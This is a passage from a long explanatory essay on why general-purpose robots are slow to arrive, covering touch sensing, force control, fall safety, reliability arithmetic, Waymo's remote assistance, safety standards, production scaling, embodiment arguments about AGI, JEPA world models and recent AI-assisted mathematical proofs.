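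His main example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Its machines have sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data in four years. They work without a human operator, but a few times an hour they drop a parcel and someone has to help. The recordings helped Ambi teach its robots to stack parcels as well as sort them. Stacking is only a small step from sorting, though, and the recordings have not taught a robot how to handle socks. To gather varied data this way, a company needs robots that can already do varied work. Deepak Pathak, who heads the robot company Skild, calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem".

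Cheaper equipment is making robot data easier to collect. In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, from the newsletter It Can Think, a writer who used to favour hand-designed methods describes being won over by two inventions that made recording easy. One is a low-cost pair of robot arms that an operator controls by moving a matching pair. The other is a hand-held gripper with a camera. A complete mobile kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about what a laboratory once paid for a single arm. He now believes data will eventually solve robotics, though he expects robots will have to collect much of it by practising on their own.

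Debaters could argue for data without expecting robots to match people soon. Tedrake, who argued for data, said that solving robotics "may take decades".

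## What do hands, touch, safety and reliability add to the delay?

A robot with an excellent control policy would still need hands that could carry out the policy's commands. It would also have to be safe around people and fail rarely enough to be worth owning. These problems delay invention until someone can build a machine that solves them, whereas waiting for a safety certificate or a new factory delays only the adoption of a machine that already works.

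*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, which Brooks published in September 2025, is the best-known case for slow invention. Companies were promising humanoids that would do people's manual jobs just as well for less money. Brooks wrote that expecting this within decades was "pure fantasy thinking".

### What a fingertip feels

The most common robot hand is still a pair of fingers that open and close together, a design from the mid-1960s. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but according to Brooks, none has been strong and durable enough for industrial work.

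A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to gentle pressure, which lets people feel shapes and textures. Others detect the tiny vibrations an object makes when it starts to slip, so people can tighten their grip before dropping it. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure how far each muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling.

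A film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden shows how much fingertip sensation matters. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel forces in the rest of her hand.

Video does not record these sensations. A film of her fingers would look much the same whether she was holding the match gently or about to snap it. Yet Figure and Tesla had both said they would train humanoids on video of people at work. Tesla's staff recorded theirs with five cameras on helmets and backpacks. Teleoperation loses much of the same information, because operators feel little or nothing of what the robot touches.

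Brooks also argues that in each of the great successes of neural networks, engineers had already worked out how to present the data. Speech programs slice sound into frames a few hundredths of a second long and split each frame into frequency bands, a technique that draws heavily on telephone engineering. The image networks that became dominant in 2012 looked for the same patterns in every part of a picture, a design that came from research on the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text as tokens. People have never had a way to record, store and play back touch, so nobody knows how touch data should be presented.

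Good preparation helped three times in this history, but that does not show that a robot needs a hand as sensitive as a person's. Many newer image networks also drop most of the structure Brooks describes and learn it from data instead.

A manipulation researcher who commented under the essay read the match test differently. The woman had relied on touch all her life, he wrote, yet she found a way to manage without it in about 20 seconds, and he expected her to get much better with practice. His own group's robot hand can handle objects for long periods with no sensing, because its soft material gives way around them. Brooks gave a more convincing example of the value of touch in another reply. He can reach into a pocket of his bag that he cannot see into, recognise the objects there and pull out the one he wants.

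### Robots with a sense of touch

Chris Paxton, a robot-learning researcher, replied to Brooks in *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*. He agreed that touch is useful, especially for gripping unfamiliar objects, but said everyone in the field already knew this. The Figure 03 has touch sensors in its hands, and 1X's Neo can measure force through the tendons that move its joints. Paxton also argued that a camera on the wrist can do many of the same jobs, such as showing what the gripper is doing inside a cupboard.

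*Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) tested that last point. Some robots had touch sensors, others had wrist cameras, and all had cameras elsewhere.

| Task | Success with touch sensors | Success with wrist cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Getting an object out of an opaque bag | 81.7% | 50.0% |
| Inserting a plug | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 71.7% | 46.7% |

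The difference for the plug could be due to chance, but the other two differences are probably real. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* also found that adding wrist cameras to touch sensors did not help robots pick up the whiteboard eraser. Robots with touch alone picked it up in 48 of 60 attempts, and robots with both in 42.

Touch seems to matter most after the robot has grasped something. *τ* (2026) removed the touch module from a model that had been using it. The robot still picked up every object, but its success at whole tasks fell from 71% to 29%. *3DTouch* (2026) added touch to a five-fingered hand, recording the location and force of each contact, and average success on five real tasks rose by 42 percentage points.

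Brooks's worry about missing touch data looks less serious after *SimpleTouch* (2026). Its model averaged 77.5% on six tasks after 50 demonstrations of each. The model's policy was not first trained on a large collection of touch recordings, yet it beat a model that had that training. A network can also sometimes predict touch readings from images. In the simulated tests of *Imagining the Sense of Touch* (2026), robots succeeded 53.6% of the time with vision alone, 58.2% with touch sensors and 57.5% with predicted readings. Simulators model contact poorly, though, so this test may understate what real touch adds.

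Brooks was therefore right that video alone leaves out something important, but robots have gained a lot from fairly simple touch sensors. Some of his examples of dexterity also needed less touch than he expected. Using cameras and simple grippers, Physical Intelligence's robots did ten of Holson's household challenges, which Brooks had cited as things humanoids could not do, and succeeded about half the time.

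### Pressing without breaking things

Touch sensors tell a robot how hard it is pressing, but the robot also has to control that force. Writing on a whiteboard is a good example. Engineers can program an arm to behave as if a spring were attached to it, and the force of a spring is its stiffness multiplied by the distance it is pushed:

*F* = *kx*

If the board is five millimetres closer than the robot has calculated, an arm with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre will press with 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag, and ruin the pen. An arm with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre will press with one newton, about the weight of a small apple.

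Engineers have known how to do this for more than 40 years, but the older methods need detailed knowledge of the robot, the job and the surroundings. Vision-language-action models mostly learn to move from one position to another. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) explains that many robots compensate by moving slowly, so that small errors in position do less harm. This is one reason robots take so much longer than people to do housework. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, said her team had been surprised by how much position control could do, but she did not think it would be enough to open a bottle.

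Force also explains some of the trouble robots have with stairs and doors. Quanta Magazine asked two veterans of humanoid robotics whether their best-known robots could manage any staircase or doorway. "Not reliably," said Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics. Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, did not think the problem was totally solved either.

Tedrake, who argued for data in the Atlanta debate, thinks that anyone who blames the hardware is "making excuses", because the same robots are far more capable when a person controls them remotely. This is good evidence that the hardware is adequate for any job an operator has done, but not for lighting a match by touch, because the operator cannot feel the match either. Most of the roboticists in the article expected to need better hands and touch sensors as well as better software, but none thought they would need a breakthrough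 such as artificial muscles.

### When a full-size robot falls

Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking humanoid. These robots keep their balance with powerful electric motors, which move the legs quickly when the robot starts to tip. If the robot still falls, its heavy metal limbs are already moving fast. When a reader asked why the robot could not switch off its motors, Brooks replied that this would not remove the energy already in the limbs, and compared the result to a falling axe.

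Small humanoids seem safe, but the danger grows much faster than the height. The energy a falling robot gains from gravity is its mass (*m*) times the strength of gravity (*g*) times the distance its centre of mass drops (*h*):

*E* = *mgh*

Doubling a robot's length, width and depth makes it eight times as heavy if its materials stay the same. When it falls, its centre of mass also drops twice as far, so it hits with 16 times the energy. A ten-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 40 centimetres gains about 39 joules. The doubled version weighs 80 kilograms, drops 80 centimetres and gains about 627 joules, as much as an eight-kilogram dumbbell falling eight metres. Brooks gives a factor of eight because he counts the extra mass but not the extra distance.

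Paxton considers this a much stronger argument against home humanoids than the one about touch. He proposes making them lighter. Neo weighs 30 kilograms, so it would hit with three-eighths of the energy of an 80-kilogram robot falling the same distance. It also has a soft covering, and its tendons cannot jerk the limbs as suddenly as the motors in some other humanoids.

The danger of falling is mainly a reason to doubt robots with legs. A robot with arms on a wide, heavy base could do many of the same jobs on one floor. Brooks expects that within fifteen years there will be plenty of robots that people call humanoids, but that many will have wheels and some will have three arms.

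### Why 99% is not enough

Most physical jobs have many steps, and one bad mistake can ruin the result. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and the steps don't affect one another, its chance of getting through *n* steps without a failure is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
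| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will fail at a 50-step job about two times in five. Raising that rate to 99.9% cuts failures to about one in twenty, though someone watching the robot load one plate might not notice the difference. If the better robot did the dishes daily, it would still fail about once every three weeks, and a company with 10,000 such robots would have to deal with nearly 500 failures a day.

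These numbers improve a lot if the robot can recover from its failures. Suppose a robot with 99% success per step detects nine out of ten of its failures and retries those steps once. Its chance of finishing the 50-step job rises from about 60% to 95%, almost as high as if each step failed one-tenth as often. If it detects only half of its failures, the chance is 78%. Robots can learn to recover, as the laundry robot did when people corrected its mistakes.

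But a second try doesn't help if the first one broke the glass. It may not help with a slippery plate either, because whatever made the first attempt fail is still there. Recovery also takes time, which is a problem for robots that are already slow.

Paxton's main worry was whether robots that learn by copying people could ever become reliable enough to sell. He thinks trial-and-error training is at least part of the answer, and he cites three research projects in which it raised success rates to as high as 100% on some tasks.

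However, an unreliable robot can still get a perfect score in a test. A robot that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 100 attempts without a mistake, but if it failed that often at each step, it would finish a 50-step job only 22% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure. For most jobs nobody has done this, so part of the delay is the time it takes to find the rare failures and fix them.

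### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars show how long that can take. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987. The idea began to seem practical in 2007, when the Pentagon's research agency held the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars. In 2012, a prototype from the Google project that became Waymo drove Brooks onto a motorway and safely back to the office.

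That same year, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a fleet of cars without steering wheels by 2021, but it never delivered them. In October 2020 Waymo opened a paid driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area.

The wait was therefore 33 years from the Munich car in 1987, 13 from the Urban Challenge in 2007 and eight from Brooks's ride in 2012. A forecast for robots based on this history depends on which of those stages they have reached. Cooking dinner looks more like the 1987 stage, but folding T-shirts in unfamiliar homes looks more like 2007 or 2012, because the robots already cope with places they have never seen.

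Driverless cars have been adopted slowly since they were invented. Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It gave 1.53 million rides in California that month, about 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). But its cars had no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove there that quarter. Earlier in the year, Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months.

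Waymo says little about the size of its fleet, so the number of cars is uncertain. Brooks writes that it has a licence for about 4,000 in San Francisco. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of just over 1,200 cars in that area and 3,600 or more across the ten largest fleets. Brooks and Bloomberg could both be right, because a company need not run every car it has a licence for. Either way, six years after the first paid driverless rides, Waymo's cars are a tiny fraction of those on American roads.

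### How much help do the cars get?

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven self-driving companies how often remote staff step in, and reported that all seven refused to say.

Waymo says its remote staff give advice but never drive. In a February 2026 letter to Markey, it said about 70 were on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. A car asks for help when something is unclear and can reject the answer, according to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). But the advice can be important, since staff may choose a lane or propose a path for the car to follow (Tangermann, *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*).

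Data from California's regulator now partly answer Markey's question. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance between July and September 2026, or about four for every 100 rides and one every 206 miles. At least 96% of rides therefore needed no such stop. Seventy people also could not be steering several thousand cars. The cars drive themselves, and people help decide what to do in some unusual situations.

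This arrangement works as a business because each person can look after dozens of cars. The laundry robot needed a person to control it 8% of the time, so one operator could serve at most twelve such robots, and only if no two ever needed help at the same time.

Requests for help sometimes come all at once. A power cut can switch off the traffic lights across a district, and every self-driving car there may then need advice. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that power cuts and Fourth of July traffic jams had both caused trouble for self-driving cars in the city. A faulty software update could similarly leave many home robots needing help at the same time.

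Driving is an imperfect guide to housework. It needs only one set of skills, on roads with painted lines and written rules, whereas a general-purpose robot has to handle thousands of kinds of object. But a car's mistake at 60 miles an hour can kill people, while a robot arm that drops one sock in a hundred is only annoying. Companies can therefore start selling simple household robots that are much less reliable than a driverless taxi has to be.

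### Safety rules are still in draft

A two-legged robot can fall on someone if it loses power, so safety rules written for robots bolted to the floor do not fit it. The international standards body ISO is drafting *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* for robots that have to balance. In June 2026 the standard was still a committee draft. Novanta, a parts supplier involved in the work, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028.

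Even then, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A separate part will set rules for installing the robots in particular workplaces. Another standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers homes, and in June 2026 ISO was close to approving a new version. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International warned that existing standards overlooked both balance and people with no training in working with robots. Fernholz reports in *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics* that Prather also told the New York Times that humanoids in homes, especially teleoperated ones, were "new territory".

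ISO standards are voluntary, so the lack of one does not stop a company from selling a humanoid. Factories usually keep people and robots apart for safety. A commenter who seemed to work for Agility told Brooks that 24 months was a conservative estimate for an industrial robot that could safely leave its enclosure, but Brooks was skeptical.

Certification mostly slows adoption, but the underlying problem is partly that engineers still need to invent safer robots. Even after a committee agrees on how softly a robot must fall, for example, someone has to build one that meets the standard.

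### How fast could factories make them?

Epoch AI has estimated how quickly robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that about 16,000 humanoids were made worldwide in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but they do not trust that trend because the numbers are small and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

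With unlimited money, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant could take six to ten months. The supply of reducers, precision gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into strength, is a harder limit. The world makes about three million planetary reducers, one important type, each year. A humanoid needs about six, so that is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else buys any. Robots whose hands have many small motors would need more reducers, though the extra ones would be smaller.

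Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand takes off at the end of 2027. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. Denain and Rivière think that by the end of 2030 the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million if the supply of reducers grows quickly. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. These estimates assume that people, not advanced AI or other robots, organise and do the work.

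Making ten million robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, but that is still few robots compared with the billions of people who do physical work. At that rate, making a billion robots would take a century. If output doubled every year after reaching ten million, it would take about seven years. Fewer robots might be enough, because each one can work at night, and many jobs suit a wheeled robot or a fixed arm better than a humanoid.

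Price also affects how fast people buy robots. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that Brooks thinks robots doing real physical work might become four times cheaper at most, because they have to be strong enough to lift things. That would bring Neo's price down from $20,000 to $5,000. The price gap is already bigger than that for four-legged robots, which Chinese makers sell for over 90% less than Boston Dynamics charges. The cheapest cost about $1,600. But walking around with a camera is much easier than lifting a washing basket, so humanoids may not get as cheap.

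### From the factory to the kitchen

Installation may take longer than people expect, and there are few figures for it. Paxton thinks a new home robot will first have to explore and map the house. If it then struggles with a task, the owner or a remote operator can put on a headset and demonstrate it. The robot also needs to know some things specific to the household, such as which dishes are not safe in the dishwasher, and these change whenever someone buys a new pan. If each home needed one day of a technician's time, a million robots would keep more than 4,000 technicians busy for a year.

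In an August 2026 essay on time scales, Brooks suggests that all this will take decades. He says even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, although copying it costs nothing. For example, the free operating system Linux dates from 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Hardware takes longer, and he thinks a technology needs more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the world's economy.

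When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks called this the mistake of thinking that "this time is different". But a few examples cannot show that every technology will take as long as Linux did. AI agents already write most of the code at some of the companies that make them, only a few years after they could first write useful programs. Those companies are unusually eager to adopt the agents, but Brooks's 20 years still looks more like a common timescale for software than a minimum.

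His ten to twenty years for invention overlap with the twenty or more for adoption, so the two shouldn't be added together. ISO is drafting safety rules for humanoids before most of them can do useful work, and companies are already building factories for them. Waymo kept improving its cars while they were carrying paying passengers. When the first company builds a good general-purpose robot, the gearboxes and safety rules may be ready, but customers may still be deciding whether they want one at home.

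## Could general intelligence arrive before capable robots do?

Some people conclude from the slow progress of robots that human-level AI must be far off too. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. No robot has yet matched an insect, with all of its abilities in one self-reliant body.
2. Evolution produced insects long before it produced human reasoning.
3. Machines have to acquire abilities in the order in which evolution produced them.
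4. Getting machines from below the insect's level to the human level will take a long time.
5. Therefore, human-level AI is far off.

The first two premises are true. The fourth is debatable, since Moravec also ranked machines against animals and still expected human-level robots by 2040. But the argument depends most on the third, which treats abilities as steps in a single sequence. Without it, we can't infer anything from the first premise about how soon AI will match people at work done on a computer.

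Read literally, the survey definitions require human-level AI to do physical work, so by definition it cannot arrive before capable robots do. But robots wouldn't have to match insects first. A robot that loads dishwashers, for example, can plug itself into the wall, so it never has to find food.

### Does thought depend on a body?

The best argument for the third premise is that human thought relies on older abilities, so a machine without them would lack the foundation for it. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks called his version the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must connect its representations to the physical world by sensing and acting. A child learns what "heavy" means by lifting things, and can later use that knowledge to understand why a shelf full of books sags. A program trained only on text learns how people use the word, and could make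 serious mistakes in a situation nobody has written about.

When people pick up a bottle or climb stairs, they keep correcting their movements by sight. *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025) quotes Deepak Pathak of the robot company Skild, who similarly calls this interaction "the root reason for human general intelligence". People may have become intelligent this way, but machines could do so differently. Pathak was also optimistic that advances in general intelligence would soon lead to more flexible robots, which nearly reverses the order in the third premise.

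Some evidence from people also counts against the premise. Children born with conditions that leave them barely able to move can still learn to talk and reason. This suggests that a mind can develop without skilled hands and legs, though it doesn't show that a mind needs no body at all, because these children still see, hear and feel.

Brooks also has an argument for a long wait that doesn't depend on insects. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he compares today's neural networks to early aeroplanes and human-level intelligence to the Moon. Aeroplanes changed the world, but a century of improving them would never have got anyone to the Moon, which took rockets. Nobody knows how strong the gravity is in this analogy. If the Earth were four times as wide, he writes, chemical rockets might never be powerful enough.

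Brooks admits that he held the belief before he found the analogy, so the analogy explains his view but adds no evidence for it. The history of flight doesn't clearly favour a long wait either. The first Moon landing, in 1969, came 66 years after the first powered flight, in 1903, and Brooks had said he was uneasy with forecasts of two, three or even seven decades for human-level AI.

### What Yann LeCun thinks is missing

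Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models have succeeded because "language is easy", according to Kahn (2026) in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. They can pass a bar exam and write code, but LeCun says that they cannot deal with the real world, and that this is why nobody has a domestic robot. He thinks that planning requires predicting the consequences of one's actions, and that language models lack the world model needed to do this.

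Language is easier to predict than video because a model can give a probability to every token in a fixed list, while nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video. A program that tries to predict whole frames also has to guess details that are practically unpredictable, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

In 2022, LeCun introduced an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns a video into lists of numbers that summarise its contents. A second network, the predictor, uses the summary of one part of the video to estimate the summary of another part that the engineers have hidden. Training makes the estimate more accurate, and the encoder can omit details that are hard to predict, such as the movement of leaves.

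A network could learn to give every video the same summary, which would make its predictions perfect but useless. Engineers can prevent this in several ways, such as taking the target summaries from a slowly changing copy of the encoder that training cannot adjust directly.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested the idea on robot arms, with LeCun as a co-author. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of robot recordings, so that it could estimate how a scene would change after a particular movement. The robot uses this to plan:

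1. A person gives it a picture of the goal, such as the gripper holding a cup, and the encoder summarises the picture.
2. The computer tries out 800 random movements in the predictor.
3. It keeps the ones that end closest to the goal, generates new movements similar to them, and repeats this several times.
4. The robot makes the resulting movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

"Closest" here means the lowest value of

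*E*(*a*) = ‖*P*(*a*, *z*) − *z*<sub>goal</sub>‖

where *a* is the movement, *z* is the summary of the current view, *P* is the predictor and *z*<sub>goal</sub> is the summary of the goal picture. The double bars mean adding up the differences between the two lists of numbers, ignoring minus signs.

The team tried each task ten times in each of two laboratories that were not in the training data. They compared the results with those of Octo, an older model that learned by copying demonstrations.

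| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

This is a good result for so little robot data, but people had to help the robot. For the last two tasks, they gave it two extra pictures showing the intermediate stages. They also tried different camera positions by hand until one worked well. Planning took 16 seconds per movement, or nearly five minutes for the 18 movements allowed in a pick-and-place task. Planning by predicting whole video frames took four minutes per movement.

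### Have world models improved since?

World models have become much larger and need less help. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with up to eight billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. A single goal picture was enough for these models to plan how to pick something up and put it down. The team also found a scaling law for the prediction error, *L*:

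*L*(*C*) = *A* *C*<sup>α − γ ln *C*</sup> + *E*

*C* is the computing power used in training, *E* is the error that no amount of computing power would remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The exponent contains *C*, so the benefit of a tenfold increase in computing power varies with scale.

Models with lower prediction error performed better on robots. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while those with at least two billion parameters kept the gripper closed. But the tasks on the real arm were limited to grasping, lifting, and picking and placing.

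Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA Policy*, found direct support for LeCun's view that machines can learn a lot by watching. They first trained a predictor on videos with written instructions but no record of the robot's commands. This raised success from 45% to 80% on two real two-armed tasks and from 79% to 92% in a simulated test, compared with 82% in that test from training longer on the original demonstrations. But the videos showed robot arms, so the predictor had less to learn than it would from videos of people.

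Other results vary widely. In *Slot-JEPA* (2026), representing a scene as separate objects raised a model's success at robot-arm planning from 35% to 86%. But in *JEPA-ICL* (2026), adding a plan to the model raised its success on 50 two-armed tasks only from 35.6% to 37.4%. Many of these predictors also give only one answer, which is a problem when a scene could develop in several ways. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, describes a version that can represent several possible futures, but its developers had tested it only in theory and in toy experiments.

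These experiments support LeCun's claim that predicting the physical world helps robots, but they don't show that language is the wrong place to start. Physical Intelligence built π0.7 on a network trained on pictures and text. It can fold shirts with robot arms it has never used for folding, while RoboJEPA picks things up and puts them down. The two approaches can be combined, and Zhang and colleagues' model takes written instructions.

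*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July LeCun still called language models a dead end. AMI Labs, the company he founded after leaving Meta in late 2025, has raised $1.03 billion. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* quotes its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, as saying that the company was starting with fundamental research and would not have a product in three months. He also predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise money.

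None of this supports the third premise. V-JEPA 2 was trained on the equivalent of 114 years of video before it was given any robot data, and nobody first had to build a robot that could match a bee. If LeCun is right, engineers need a better way for machines to learn about the physical world, and they might find one soon. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also thinks today's models lack something important, and that fixing this might take one or two breakthroughs, but in January he put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%.

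### Proofs by machines that have never held a pencil

If machines had to acquire abilities in the order they evolved, no machine could do advanced mathematics until one had matched an insect. In November 2026, AI did some of the hardest mathematics there is.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala thought a proof was probably not close. The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a proof-checking language, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

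According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, but his first impression of the new proof was that its approach was completely different.

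Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about what computers can calculate efficiently. It concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, they are:

- the determinant, *ad* − *bc*
- the permanent, *ad* + *bc*

The determinant and the permanent of a 13-by-13 grid each have more than six billion terms when written out in full. Mathematicians have long known a shortcut for the determinant. According to the new theorem, the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Anthropic's 70-page paper credits an internal research version of Claude as its author, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

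OpenAI published nine more papers the day after that. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes one that settled a question open since 1969: how fast a computer can multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers. The number of steps grows roughly as *n*<sup>2.25</sup>, and no method can do fundamentally better. The result matters outside mathematics because such multiplications take up most of the computing time in neural networks. The new method's usefulness will depend on how well it runs on real chips.

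AI can also work for days with little help. Claude, working largely autonomously, took 11 days to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer could check. Software work outside mathematics now needs less human help too. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes an experiment in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, which involves many steps besides writing code.

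These results are strong evidence against a single ladder, because no robot can yet forage like an ant.

Language models are a much stronger challenge to the ladder than chess programs were, because the same kind of system can write software, answer questions about medicine and control a robot arm, though slowly. Chess programs could only play chess, so a defender of the ladder could reply that machines have always been better than people at narrow tasks, and that nobody took pocket calculators as evidence that bodies are unimportant to intelligence.

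A better reply is that language models learn from the writing of people who have bodies. A model can learn that a wet plate is slippery because someone wrote it down. Perhaps bodies did have to come first, and human bodies met that requirement. But this reply gives up the third premise, because engineers don't have to rebuild each stage if a machine can learn from what people wrote after reaching it.

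The proofs don't show that AI is at human level in everything done on a computer, since a model might solve the hardest problem in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that the ability behind the proofs might not extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and coding.

### A middle position

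The wedding example is close to a distinction that Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan consider central. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think people and organisations will set the pace of that transformation.

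Kapoor and colleagues chart views of AI on two scales, how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. Many company leaders are high on the first and low on the second, while people who want to fit AI into existing institutions are the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues want to be high on both.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may soon find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. One side of the debate ignores the trials and the other treats them as settling the question, while Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make them faster.

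Their evidence for the chasm includes a small experiment in which they gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the main questions from two unpublished papers. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers.

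AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents proposed some impressive ideas but abandoned them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats to the paper instead of trying something else, and they finished with more than half their budget unspent.

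The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers, who had spent months on the same questions themselves, knew that an AI had written the answers. The team also acknowledges that its leaders are known for their position in this debate. The experiment predates the models released in autumn 2026, so it may already understate what agents can do. Still, its results fit the Riemann proof fairly well, because Alpöge chose the direction and Lean could check every step.

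How easily a task's results can be checked is a better guide to what AI will do next than a progression from insect abilities to human ones. This is true of office work as well as physical work. An agent can test whether a program runs, but it can't test whether a new pension policy will seem fair to employees in ten years. Nor can a simulator score whether a grandmother feels safe while a robot helps her out of the bath. If progress on open-ended office work is slow, it will be because the answers are hard to judge, not because engineers haven't built an artificial insect.

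The distinction is not permanent either, because people can sometimes make a task easier to check. They did this for mathematical proofs by building programs such as Lean. Human judges can also score answers that no computer can check, though this is slower and the judges may disagree.

### Could AI researchers shorten the path to capable robots?

If AI can do research before robots can do housework, it might help to build the robots. How much it helps depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl's law, which Kapoor and Narayanan apply to AI research, gives the overall speed-up as

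1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

where *p* is the share of the time that goes to the work AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose a good household robot would take 20 years to develop without AI's help, and AI makes some of the work 100 times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7 times | 12.1 years |
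| 80% | 4.8 times | 4.2 years |
| 95% | 16.8 times | 1.2 years |

Even an infinitely fast AI could not shorten the first project to less than 12 years, because the other 60% of the work would still take that long. This calculation is only a rough guide, since it assumes that the steps happen one after another and that AI does not speed up the slow ones.

The share of the work that can go fast is probably large. AI agents can already write control programs, and they could improve simulators, design the scoring for simulated practice and check thousands of hours of recordings for mistakes. Robotics also has many goals that can be checked, such as getting a simulated hand to put a peg into a hole. Agents could make progress on those even if they remain poor at open-ended research.

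Better prediction could make some tests on real robots unnecessary. Zholus and colleagues found that a model's prediction error on recordings was a good guide to how well it would control a robot. An engineer could therefore discard most of a hundred candidate models without trying them on a robot arm. But the team needed more than 50,000 test episodes, on real and simulated robots, to establish this for a few simple tasks, and nobody knows whether it would hold for harder ones such as folding a fitted sheet.

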